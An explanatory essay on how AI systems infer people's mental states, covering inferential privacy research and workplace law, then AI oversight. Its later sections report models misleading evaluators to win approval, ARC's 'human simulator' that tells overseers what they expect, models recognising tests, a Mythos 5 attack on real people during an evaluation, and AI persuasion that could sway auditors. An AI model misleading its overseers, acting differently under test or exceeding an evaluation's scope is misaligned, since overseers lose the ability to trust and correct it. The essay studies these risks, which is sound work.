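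A system could predict a person better than the person predicts it without understanding people especially well. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares such a system to the chess program Stockfish. It says that a person playing against Stockfish can't predict its moves without being at least as good at chess, but can easily predict that it will win. An ordinary user of a much more capable system may likewise be able to guess its goal but not what it will do to get there. Even experts can find much weaker systems hard to predict. When Peng and colleagues asked experts to forecast how the digital twins would behave, the experts generally got it wrong.

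The people who build an AI system can copy it, give each copy the same question, change one word and compare the answers, or examine its internal activity while it works. The system can't study them in the same way, because nobody can rerun a person's decision about a job a thousand times. A claim that a system predicts people better than they predict it therefore has to specify whether those people have such tools or only a conversation with the system.

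## What inferred mental states mean for privacy, and how the law treats them

A system can threaten people's privacy just by working out something they meant to keep private, even if it doesn't know them better than they know themselves. Suppose the woman considering a job in another city hasn't told anyone at work. Within a month, she asks how much leave she has left, turns down a training course and stops volunteering for projects that run into next year. She wouldn't mind her manager knowing any one of these facts, but together they may reveal that she is thinking of leaving.

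### Disclosure and inference

If the woman's sister tells the manager about the job offer, she discloses it. The manager could also infer the offer from other facts, without anyone revealing it. Researchers call protection against such inferences "inferential privacy".

Harmless facts can add up quickly. Suppose 5% of employees are planning to leave, and each of the woman's three actions is three times as common among them as among employees who are staying. By Bayes' rule, one of these actions raises the probability that she is leaving from 5% to about 14%. If the three are otherwise unrelated, all of them together multiply the odds by 27:

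1/19 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/19, a probability of about 59%

A rule that protects sensitive facts one at a time would protect none of these, because none is sensitive.

AI assistants can reveal private facts about people in the same way when they write on their behalf. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models notes about invented users. The notes contained evidence of one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. Each model then answered a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking, and a separate model tried to guess the fact from the answer. In one example, the assistant never mentions diabetes but asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies.

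When Huang and colleagues told the assistants to protect the user's privacy, three of them (GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash) stated the fact in less than 1% of cases. The model trying to infer the fact could still do so in 16% to 25% of cases, after allowing for lucky guesses. The instruction almost eliminated disclosure but reduced inference by only 16% to 38%. These rates count a case as a leak if any of five answers gave the fact away within three guesses, so a single answer would leak less often. Much of the leakage was avoidable, since the assistant could have asked, for example, whether the room had a fridge without mentioning medicine.

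Harm can follow even when every step is lawful. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cancer survivor who is legally allowed to keep the illness from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot about a fear that the cancer will return. Later, the chatbot helps fill in an insurance form and, drawing on its memory, mentions regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk, although the form does not mention cancer.

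KC and colleagues use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to explain what went wrong. The theory holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. The survivor spoke about the fear to get support, and an insurance decision is a different setting with different norms. The theory also suggests why few people would object if a close friend guessed that the woman was leaving, but many would object if her employer bought the same guess from a software company.

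### Why consent and anonymisation fit inference badly

Consent normally covers the collection of certain information for a stated purpose. When the woman joined the company, she presumably agreed to let it keep records of her leave, and perhaps neither side realised that such records help to predict resignations. Better models can also infer more from old records. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models within the same family generally infer personal attributes more accurately, with some exceptions.

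Refusing consent might not help her much either. The system learned to link these signs to resignation from the records of people who resigned before her, and she has no say over those records. The company has to keep some of the facts about her anyway, to pay her and arrange cover. She may also worry how her manager would see a refusal, and a system could treat it as a fourth sign that she might resign.

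Anonymisation means removing names and other identifying details so that the rest can be shared safely, but facts that identify nobody on their own can identify someone when combined. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that postal code, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. Text is especially hard to anonymise because the identifying clues are spread through its subject matter and style, and removing them all would leave little worth reading. Anonymisation also doesn't protect people from an employer that already knows whose messages it is analysing.

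### What models infer from text, voice and images

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) drew wide attention to this problem with *Beyond Memorization*. They gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each user, including age, location, occupation and income. The best result was about 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three guesses. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. Standard anonymisation software didn't prevent many of the inferences, because it left in local slang and similar clues.

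Staab and colleagues worked out the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles, sometimes with the help of a search engine. They assigned only 1,184 of a possible 4,160 labels, so the models were recovering facts that a careful human reader could also find. The larger change was in cost and speed. People took about 112 hours to label the profiles, while the models needed roughly a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time. Profiling 10,000 strangers is now affordable for someone who would never have paid an investigator to do it.

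Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, could check accuracy more reliably because their participants reported the facts themselves. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After removing messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, they asked Llama 3.3, an older open model, to infer three facts from the rest. The scores below are weighted F1, which counts both false alarms and missed cases in each group and is 1 for perfect answers.

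| | Llama 3.3 | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |

For at least half of the people whose country or gender the model got right, it needed only the first 5% of their history. Country is the least surprising result, since anyone writing in Portuguese was probably the Brazilian participant, and the description of the method suggests that some place names stayed in the messages. The scores for gender and age are harder to explain in these ways. A newer model would probably do better.

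Speech carries similar information. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 audio models on short clips, mostly from public lectures, by asking about eight attributes of the speaker. Nine openly available models averaged 93% accuracy on gender, but only 26% on income and 15% on education. One of them, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, reached 61% on income but only 8% on social class, which casts doubt on whether it could hear how rich someone was.

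The attributes in these three studies are all facts about a person's life rather than mental states. Zaman and Garimella came closer when they also inferred religion and voting preference for 212 of their Indian participants. Both depend on what someone believes or wants, but they usually last for years. The best score for voting preference was 0.52, from ChatGPT histories, and the best for religion was 0.83, from YouTube searches. However, about four in five Indians are Hindu, so guessing Hindu every time could also score well on religion.

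The evidence on mental states themselves is thinner. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* includes a small test in which 17 people looked at a total of 65 images and answered yes-or-no questions about what could be inferred from each. They agreed more than 90% of the time about medical and financial information, but only 55% to 68% of the time about subjective attributes such as emotional state. Random answers would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was this low even though participants only had to judge whether an image revealed an emotion, which is easier than judging which emotion it was.

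Longer-lasting mental states are probably easier to infer. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites research in which language models inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from text. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) describes a study in which data that smartphones had collected in the background helped predict changes in the severity of a person's depression. Depression can affect someone's writing for months, so evidence of it accumulates, unlike evidence of a passing irritation. An employee therefore has more reason to worry about software detecting months of unhappiness at work than their reaction to this morning's meeting.

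People also reveal a lot directly. More than a third of the 1.24 million messages that Zaman and Garimella collected contained personal information, and about 12% of those messages concerned the user's mental state, personality or mood. A company that stores such conversations can learn a lot about its users' minds without inferring anything.

### When the inference is right and when it is wrong

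More accurate inferences about people's mental states expose more of what they wanted to keep private. They also reduce the errors that can lead to unjust treatment, such as a manager passing over a contented employee for promotion because software has labelled her as unhappy.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are secretly discontented, and that a system judges contented and discontented employees equally accurately.

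| | System that is right 70% of the time | System that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Discontented employees it exposes | 70 | 95 |
| Contented employees it wrongly flags | 270 | 45 |
| Share of flagged employees who are discontented | 21% | 68% |

The better system makes far fewer mistakes, but it exposes 25 more people. A perfect system would wrongly flag nobody and expose all 100. Accuracy also makes the system more tempting to use. A manager might ignore flags that are right only one time in five, but would probably act on flags that are right two times in three.

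The two harms can fall on different people. The model in Zaman and Garimella's study correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, often because it treated an interest in technical subjects as a sign that the user was a man. It also placed many Nigerian and Pakistani users in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills. It identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. This kept their age private, but an advertiser or employer relying on the model would have treated them as younger.

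Horiuchi argues that mistaken inferences and the exploitation of correct ones need different safeguards. Testing a system for the employer's intended use and letting employees challenge its results can reduce the harm from errors, but neither stops an employer from exploiting a correct inference. Preventing that requires limits on secret inference and on what the employer may do with the result. Errors are currently the more common problem when systems infer emotions, because people's faces are a poor guide to what they feel. For depression or a plan to resign, exposure could become a greater danger than error as systems improve.

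### Mental privacy and the case for protecting inferences

Mental privacy broadly means being able to keep one's thoughts and feelings from others, but many writers use the term more narrowly. *On Neurorights* reports that it generally refers to a person's right not to have others intrude into or collect their brain data without permission. Under this narrower definition, an employer who infers an employee's mood from her emails does not intrude on her mental privacy.

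The narrow definition reflects early concern about brain imaging. Advances in that field were the main reason the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a human right to mental privacy in their 2017 paper *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*. They retell a *Star Trek* story in which Captain Kirk wants a telepath to read every visitor's mind to find one spy. An assistant objects that this would probably invade the privacy of many innocent people, much the same problem as in screening a mostly honest group for liars.

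Ienca has since joined the legal scholar Nita Farahany in arguing for wider protection. In *Beyond neural data*, Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) use the term "cognitive biometrics" for data that consumer devices and AI can use to reveal what people think, feel and want. These devices include fitness trackers, virtual reality headsets and brain-computer interfaces. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, Ienca and Farahany fear that existing neural-data laws protect raw recordings but not what companies infer by combining them with other digital data. A company could still sell an inference about someone's mental health or politics.

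Horiuchi extends the argument by comparing two versions of a job application. In one, software uses data from a wearable brain sensor to calculate a score that labels the applicant emotionally unstable, and the employer receives that score. In the other, software calculates the same score from the applicant's writing. The score, its accuracy and the employer's use of it are identical, so the applicant has equal reason to object to both. If only brain data had legal protection, an employer could avoid the law by using the applicant's writing instead.

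Horiuchi therefore proposes rules that apply whenever technology produces a claim about an identifiable person's mental state, whatever evidence it uses. Their strictness would depend on how the employer or company obtained the evidence and what it did with the result. A mood diary that stays on someone's own phone would need few safeguards. A score that affects hiring would need testing, independent review and a way to contest it. The rules would almost always forbid secretly inferring political beliefs to exclude job applicants.

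The main objection is that brain data are different. *Mental privacy* argues that they need special protection because they can reveal subconscious and involuntary activity that people may not recognise in themselves. That is a good reason for extra rules about implants, especially ones that can also stimulate the brain, but a weaker reason to leave out behaviour, since a pulse or a widening pupil is also involuntary and a camera can measure both. People can also decline to wear a brain sensor much more easily than they can avoid showing their faces or writing emails. *Mental privacy* also argues that if thought is inviolable, the data from which others can infer it should be too. Taken literally, this principle would cover a great deal of behaviour.

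A law that protected everything from which someone could infer a mental state would be far too broad, because people infer each other's moods all day. Horiuchi therefore excludes unaided human judgement, along with ordinary recommendations based only on what a customer has bought or said they like. Another worry is that a legal category of "mental data" would lend credibility to bad science, for example by implying that software that labels a face "angry" has measured anger. Horiuchi replies that the rules would cover a claim about someone's mind without treating it as true, and could require an employer to discard it.

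Horiuchi thinks the most serious objection is that the law should regulate harmful uses and leave inferences alone. If the harm is being refused a job, a rule about hiring decisions may be simpler and easier to enforce. But a score can pass through several companies before anyone uses it, and by then nobody may remember how uncertain it was or what it was for. The applicant may never learn it existed. Rules about use seem right for the final decision, but they give people little chance to correct a false inference before it reaches the person deciding. Horiuchi also concedes that the proposed thresholds are provisional and that nobody has tested the scheme.

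### Laws on brain data and personal data

Most laws specifically about mental privacy cover only measurements of the nervous system. Chile's constitution directs lawmakers to protect brain activity and information that comes from it. California's consumer privacy law treats neural data as sensitive, but its definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Colorado's protection applies only to data that someone uses, or intends to use, for identification.

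The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no category for mental states either, but it applies to personal data from any source. As Horiuchi explains, an inference about someone's health, religion or politics may receive the GDPR's stronger protection for those subjects. An inference that someone is bored or resentful generally would not, though the rules on personal data and profiling would still apply. The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have serious effects. An employer can't avoid this restriction by having a manager approve every result without considering it.

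In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a broader, non-binding standard. It asks governments to consider treating any data that allow inferences about mental states as sensitive, even if the data don't come from the brain. *Closed-loop cognitive state control* notes that the standard also warns against using neurotechnology at work to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees.

### The EU's ban on emotion inference

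The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR in workplaces and educational institutions. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions there, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a school can't use a camera to score how bored its pupils are.

The ban may cover only systems that use biometric data, which come from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or voice. The Act defines an emotion-recognition system as one that uses biometric data, but the article containing the ban doesn't repeat this condition. According to Horiuchi, the European Commission's guidelines still apply the condition to the ban, which excludes software that infers emotion from the content of written text. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban more broadly.

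The EU amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the obligations for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Horiuchi reports no change to the ban on emotion inference.

### California's AB 1883

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. Like most of the state's new laws, it should take effect on 1 January. The law responds to products that companies already sell. *AB 1883* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, quotes a trade union federation describing software that monitored call-centre workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana. The software checked whether workers sounded happy and receptive, and told supervisors who had needed the most prompting.

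The committee called the accuracy of such tools an open question. There is also little evidence that employers' electronic surveillance in general improves performance, according to a review by the psychologist Cornelius König described in Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026).

The law prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to collect neural data or to recognise, infer or predict someone's emotional state. The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), defines neural data as information that comes from measuring the nervous system and "is not inferred from nonneural information". But the prohibition on inferring emotions has no such limit, so it applies whether the evidence comes from a brain sensor, a webcam or an email. This is close to what Horiuchi recommends.

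For mental states other than emotions, whether the prohibition applies still depends on the source of the evidence. The committee describes the SmartCap, a headband that measures brainwaves to detect tiredness in miners and other workers. An AI system that uses such a headband collects neural data, so the prohibition appears to cover that system. A camera that detects drooping eyelids collects no neural data, and tiredness is probably not an emotional state, so an employer could use the camera for the same purpose.

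The headband might still be lawful because of an unclear clause about safety. Under this clause, the law doesn't prohibit surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if" they fall outside the two prohibited uses. This could permit any tool whose purpose is safety, including the headband, or only safety tools that neither infer emotions nor collect neural data. The April version of the bill clearly had the second meaning, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reads the final version the same way. But the final wording is looser, so an employer could argue for the first meaning.

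Lawmakers narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), earlier versions would also have stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer a worker's religion, disability or involvement in legally protected activities, or to make inferences from how someone walks. Business groups had objected that a security camera can't switch itself off during a strike, and that employers need tools to detect shouting or dangerous driving. The April version also covered independent contractors, but the final law covers only employees. It would not protect Horiuchi's job applicant, because the company hasn't hired her yet.

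The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the law doesn't specify what counts as one violation. A company that scored 2,000 employees once could face a maximum penalty of $500 or $1 million, depending on whether a court counted one violation for each use of the system or one for each employee. Courts can also award punitive damages. The law exempts some work on aircraft, defence and space where employers need surveillance to comply with federal rules or contracts.

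### Three cases at work

The table shows how the two bans would probably apply to three ways of inferring how an employee feels, if the Commission's guidelines on the EU ban are correct.

| What the employer's system does | Does the EU ban apply? | Does AB 1883 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A camera reads a frown as anger | Yes, unless the purpose is medical or safety | Yes, subject to the unclear safety clause |
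| Software infers mood from written messages | No | Yes, subject to the unclear safety clause |
| A system deduces discontent from schedules alone | No | Only if discontent is an emotional state |

The easiest case is a system that infers from an employee's frown that he is angry, because it uses biometric data to infer an emotion at work. Neither ban depends on whether the inference is correct, so the employer can't defend the system by showing that it is accurate, and the employee doesn't have to prove that he wasn't angry.

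The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only detects an obvious expression, such as a frown or a smile, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. A system that reported only "frowned for 12 minutes" might be lawful until a manager used the figure to judge the employee's mood. AB 1883 raises a similar question because it prohibits the tool from recognising or inferring emotions but lets managers draw their own conclusions from what they see.

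The two laws differ most clearly in the second case. Software that reads employees' messages and reports who is resentful falls outside the EU ban, though the GDPR still applies. AB 1883 prohibits it, because the bill defines a surveillance tool to include any system that collects employees' communications, and its ban applies regardless of how the AI reaches its conclusion.

The EU's distinction is hard to justify by how much each kind of evidence reveals. People judge others' thoughts better from a transcript than from silent video, and language models can judge emotion well from words alone. A call centre in Paris could break the law by analysing the tone of an employee's voice on a call, but not by analysing the transcript. Yet the transcript may reveal more about whether she is pleased or upset. The ban makes more sense as a response to unreliable science about faces. It would then address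 the harm from errors, but would not protect people from more accurate inferences drawn from text.

Some text software records only behaviour. Burger King's AI assistant, Patty, monitors employees' headsets for phrases associated with friendliness, and the company told the Associated Press that it would use Patty for coaching rather than for tracking individuals, according to HR Dive. Counting how often someone says "thank you" doesn't require inferring how they feel, so AB 1883 probably permits it. If the same system reported that a cashier seemed unhappy, based on her no longer saying "thank you", the prohibition would apply.

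Inferring discontent from schedules is the hardest case. Suppose a system detects that an employee has stopped swapping shifts to help colleagues, refuses overtime and now leaves exactly on time. She isn't filmed, and the system doesn't read her messages. Schedules aren't biometric data, so the EU ban wouldn't apply. AB 1883 could apply, since its definition of surveillance tools includes time tracking, but it doesn't define "emotional state", and discontent might count as a feeling or as an opinion about the job. The inference could also be wrong, because a happy employee who has just started evening classes might behave the same way.

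The employer could avoid the question by having the system predict her behaviour or intentions instead, for example that she has a 70% chance of resigning or that she probably intends to resign. Neither is obviously a claim about an emotional state, although a manager could use either much like a report of discontent. The same is true of a score for how likely she is to join a union. The union federation told the committee that one company, Perceptyx, claims it could build a "union vulnerability index" to show which groups of workers are most likely to organise. The provision on protected activities might have covered such a score, but lawmakers removed it. Other labour laws may still restrict what an employer does with the result.

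Horiuchi's proposal addresses relabelling by focusing on how an employer actually uses a score. Calling it "engagement" or "risk" wouldn't help the employer if managers treated it as evidence of what someone feels or intends. But someone would still have to find out how managers used the score, and an employee who notices only that her manager has stopped offering her good shifts may not know that it exists.

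## What it means for AI oversight if a system can model its overseers

An AI system's overseers have power over it, because they evaluate it, correct it and can stop it, but the system may be able to infer what they believe and what they are likely to notice. In a workplace, by contrast, the employer usually has both the power and the better information. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) describes three parts of the AI overseers' work: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. All three depend on people's judgement, as does training when developers use people's ratings to shape how a model behaves.

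### Training on what evaluators believe

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones they preferred. But people can only rate what they think the model did, so when they are wrong, training rewards whatever misled them.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball and evaluators judged its attempts from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators thought it was holding the ball and approved. The software tried many movements, and the ones that won approval became more common. It didn't need any idea of what the evaluators could see. Lang and Forré also cite research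 by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models misled people with little time or expertise into overestimating how well the models had answered questions or written programs.

Suppose a company asks an AI system to check 20 contracts, and an evaluator gives one point for each contract she thinks it checked. In one report, the system has checked all 20 but put the results for five in an appendix that she doesn't open. In another, it has checked only 12 but included a tidy table with a row for each of the 20.

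| | Contracts checked | Contracts she thinks it checked | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished report | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| The report that looks finished | 12 | 20 | 20 |

Training on these scores would make the reports the evaluator overrates more common. Clearer instructions about what to value wouldn't help, because she already values the right thing and applies her rule consistently, and is wrong only about what happened. A system that could predict her beliefs could make matters worse, because it could work out which reports she would overrate instead of finding them by chance.

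### Correcting the feedback

Lang and Forré propose that developers model the evaluator's beliefs and treat her score as a judgement of what she believed happened. If developers knew that she thought the two reports covered 15 and 20 contracts, they could infer from her scores that she gives one point per contract. They could then apply that rate to the contracts the system actually checked, which gives the finished report 20 points and the other report 12.

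More formally, Lang and Forré describe anything a system does as a list of features, each present to some degree. The evaluator attaches a fixed value to each unit of each feature:

true value = sum of (actual amount of each feature × its value per unit)

feedback = sum of (amount she believes is present × its value per unit)

The values per unit are the same in both equations, so developers who know her feedback and her beliefs can solve the second equation for those values and use them in the first.

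With several features, they need several pieces of feedback. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a system has to write stories for a child called Alice. Only four features affect how much children enjoy a story, and Alice scores four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
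| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If *n* is the value of non-linear storytelling and *m* the value of moral lessons, story 2 gives *n* + *m* = 1 and story 4 gives 3*n* + 2*m* = 4, so *n* is 2 and *m* is −1. Stories 1 and 3 then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four scores are therefore enough to predict how much Alice will enjoy any other story, if someone can measure the same four features in it. If she hadn't scored story 3, the developers could learn nothing about scariness from her scores and would need other information, such as a known link between liking scary stories and disliking moral lessons.

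The same gap is more serious when an evaluator overlooks a danger. Suppose she scores four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. She believes none of the four has a flaw, so her scores are consistent with either liking flaws or hating them. A system trained on the theory that she likes them would try to produce flaws. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a flaw she does notice, solves the problem because her score for it shows how much she dislikes flaws. If the developers know which flaws she missed, they can apply that dislike to those too, so she doesn't have to catch every one.

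That condition is hard to meet, and the method has others. The value of an output has to be the sum of the values of its features. This assumption can fail, since a check of 19 contracts out of 20 might be worthless if the missing one could ruin the deal. The main version of the theory also assumes that evaluators give exact numerical scores. Most importantly, the developers have to know which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly each is present and how strongly she believes it is. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a list of the features people use.

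Lang and Forré therefore relax the last requirement. Developers could use a different, larger set of features, as long as they can translate it into the evaluator's concepts and beliefs with weighted sums. They prove that this gives the right answer if the feedback leaves no ambiguity, but a more flexible model can leave more ambiguity. In one example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. Some mirror-image positions look the same to her, so developers can't work out what she wants if they allow that she might value such positions differently, but they can if they assume that she doesn't care about the scene's orientation.

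For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model, which may already represent many human concepts. This proposal is preliminary and has not been tested experimentally. It would also require a system that predicts what evaluators will believe. Developers could use those predictions to correct mistaken feedback, but the same ability could help a system produce work that looks better than it is.

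### A model that answers as a person would

Developers can easily correct the scores for the contracts if they can count how many the system checked, but this is much harder if only the system has that information. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, described this problem in a 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge".

In ARC's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its internal predictions track whether the diamond is still there, but its overseers see only camera footage. They want to ask the system whether the diamond is safe, so they train it to answer questions, using cases where they are confident of the answer.

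Training could produce a system that reports what its own predictions imply, or it could produce what ARC called a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. The two agree whenever the footage shows the truth. If the diamond is gone but the footage looks normal, and both are asked whether the diamond is still there, the first answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". People most need an honest answer in this case, but they can't include it in the training data because they don't know it is happening.

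Suppose the training data contain 1,000 questions, and the people who wrote the answers were wrong about 10 of them. A system that reports the truth will match 990 of the answers, while a human simulator that perfectly predicts what those people would write will match all 1,000, so training will favour the simulator. Removing the 10 mistakes would make the two score equally well, but training still wouldn't favour the honest one. Similarly, different goals can produce the same behaviour, which limits what people can infer about an AI system's goals from how it behaves.

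Which kind of system emerges may depend on which is easier to learn. Simulating a person seems like extra work for a system that already has the answer. But a model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people would conclude, and its own predictions may take a form that is hard to translate into words. ARC considered a series of training methods meant to rule out the human simulator and described a way each could fail. Because ARC was looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, these failures don't show that ordinary training produces human simulators.

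A human simulator would need to separate what is true from what a particular observer believes. GPT-4o did this badly in tests by Liao and colleagues unless it had a record of what each character had seen. The skill is useful for understanding people, but ARC's worry also depends on it.

### Noticing a test

The clearest evidence that AI systems make inferences about oversight comes from cases where they infer whether they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model may mention the test in its answer or written reasoning, or the only signs that it has recognised the test may be in its internal activity.

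*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working through a problem.

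The 96% figure alone doesn't show how well Mythos 5.2 can tell a test from ordinary use. We would also need to know how often it considers the possibility that it is being tested in ordinary sessions. Suppose half of all its sessions are tests. If it also considered the possibility in 90% of ordinary sessions, a session in which it did so would have a 52% chance of being a test. If it did so in only 5% of ordinary sessions, the chance would be 95%.

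A model can also consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for such changes using tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI judge scored each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10. According to cheema, a score of 6 or more meant the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

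As cheema points out, the 43% doesn't measure the direction or size of the effect. A model that recognises a test might behave better than in ordinary use, or it might take a risk because it thinks nothing is at stake. Anthropic's guidance for Claude allows the model to notice tests but asks it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did so, its awareness of tests would no longer undermine their results.

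Models can also be wrong about their situation. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the model in simulated versions of the incident. It often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that the people weren't real may therefore not be why it attacked. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

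All of this is inference about a situation, which is much easier than inference about a particular overseer's mind. Whether a session is a test is a yes-or-no question, and the wording of a task or an oddly convenient set of files may reveal the answer. Gemini's remark comes a little closer to inference about a mind because it attributes an activity to the evaluators, but it doesn't attribute a belief or doubt to any one of them. To show that a model had inferred an overseer's beliefs, researchers would need to record what the overseer thought at the time and compare the model's guess with it, as in Ickes's test, and none of these evaluations did this.

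### Persuasion and knowledge of the person

A system that understood an overseer's mind might also be better at changing it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first released in June) compares AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted people's ratings compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI shifted them.

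| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

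AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

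None of the four experiments set out to test whether knowing the individual helped. The persuaders and the people they talked to were strangers. Two findings weakly suggest that personal knowledge wasn't essential. AI's lead held up across nearly all the demographic, political and psychological groups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, and human persuaders who said they had relied more on their partner's values, on stories or on listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. But nobody in these conversations knew much about the other person, so the findings can't show what a system with years of someone's messages could do.

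*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied a chatbot that did know something about its users. The researchers built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. People who already used another AI system could bring a document describing their preferences. After four weeks, the researchers randomly chose some users whose chatbot would covertly argue against their existing view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight more weeks, the covert arguments had moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points among users whose chatbot had been neutral until then.

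The difference arose mainly because 40% of the users in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned a basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage one. In the open conversation, the system also argued against each person's known view, so both methods used that piece of personal information. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the person. To do that, researchers would have to give a system someone's history in some conversations, withhold it in others and keep everything else the same.

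The answer may also depend on the issue. Velez and colleagues cite work by Tappin and colleagues in which both random messages and messages chosen to be especially persuasive moved opinion on a basic income. Opinion on an immigration question shifted clearly only when the researchers matched messages to the people receiving them.

The weak effect of covert persuasion should not reassure overseers much. A chatbot helping someone plan a holiday has few natural openings to discuss a basic income, but an overseer talks to an AI system about the work they have to judge. The effects in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of 10 months, but an overseer may need only an afternoon to approve a model's release. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn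 that AI systems with harmful aims could use persuasion on the people who audit them. However, the experiments involved members of the public, and trained auditors with time to check claims might be harder to sway.

### What each side can see

Overseers have much better access to an AI system than it has to them. They can examine its internal activity, as Anthropic did to look for awareness of tests, and rerun it, as Järviniemi and colleagues did after the incident. The system can observe only people's behaviour, including what they write and the ratings they give.

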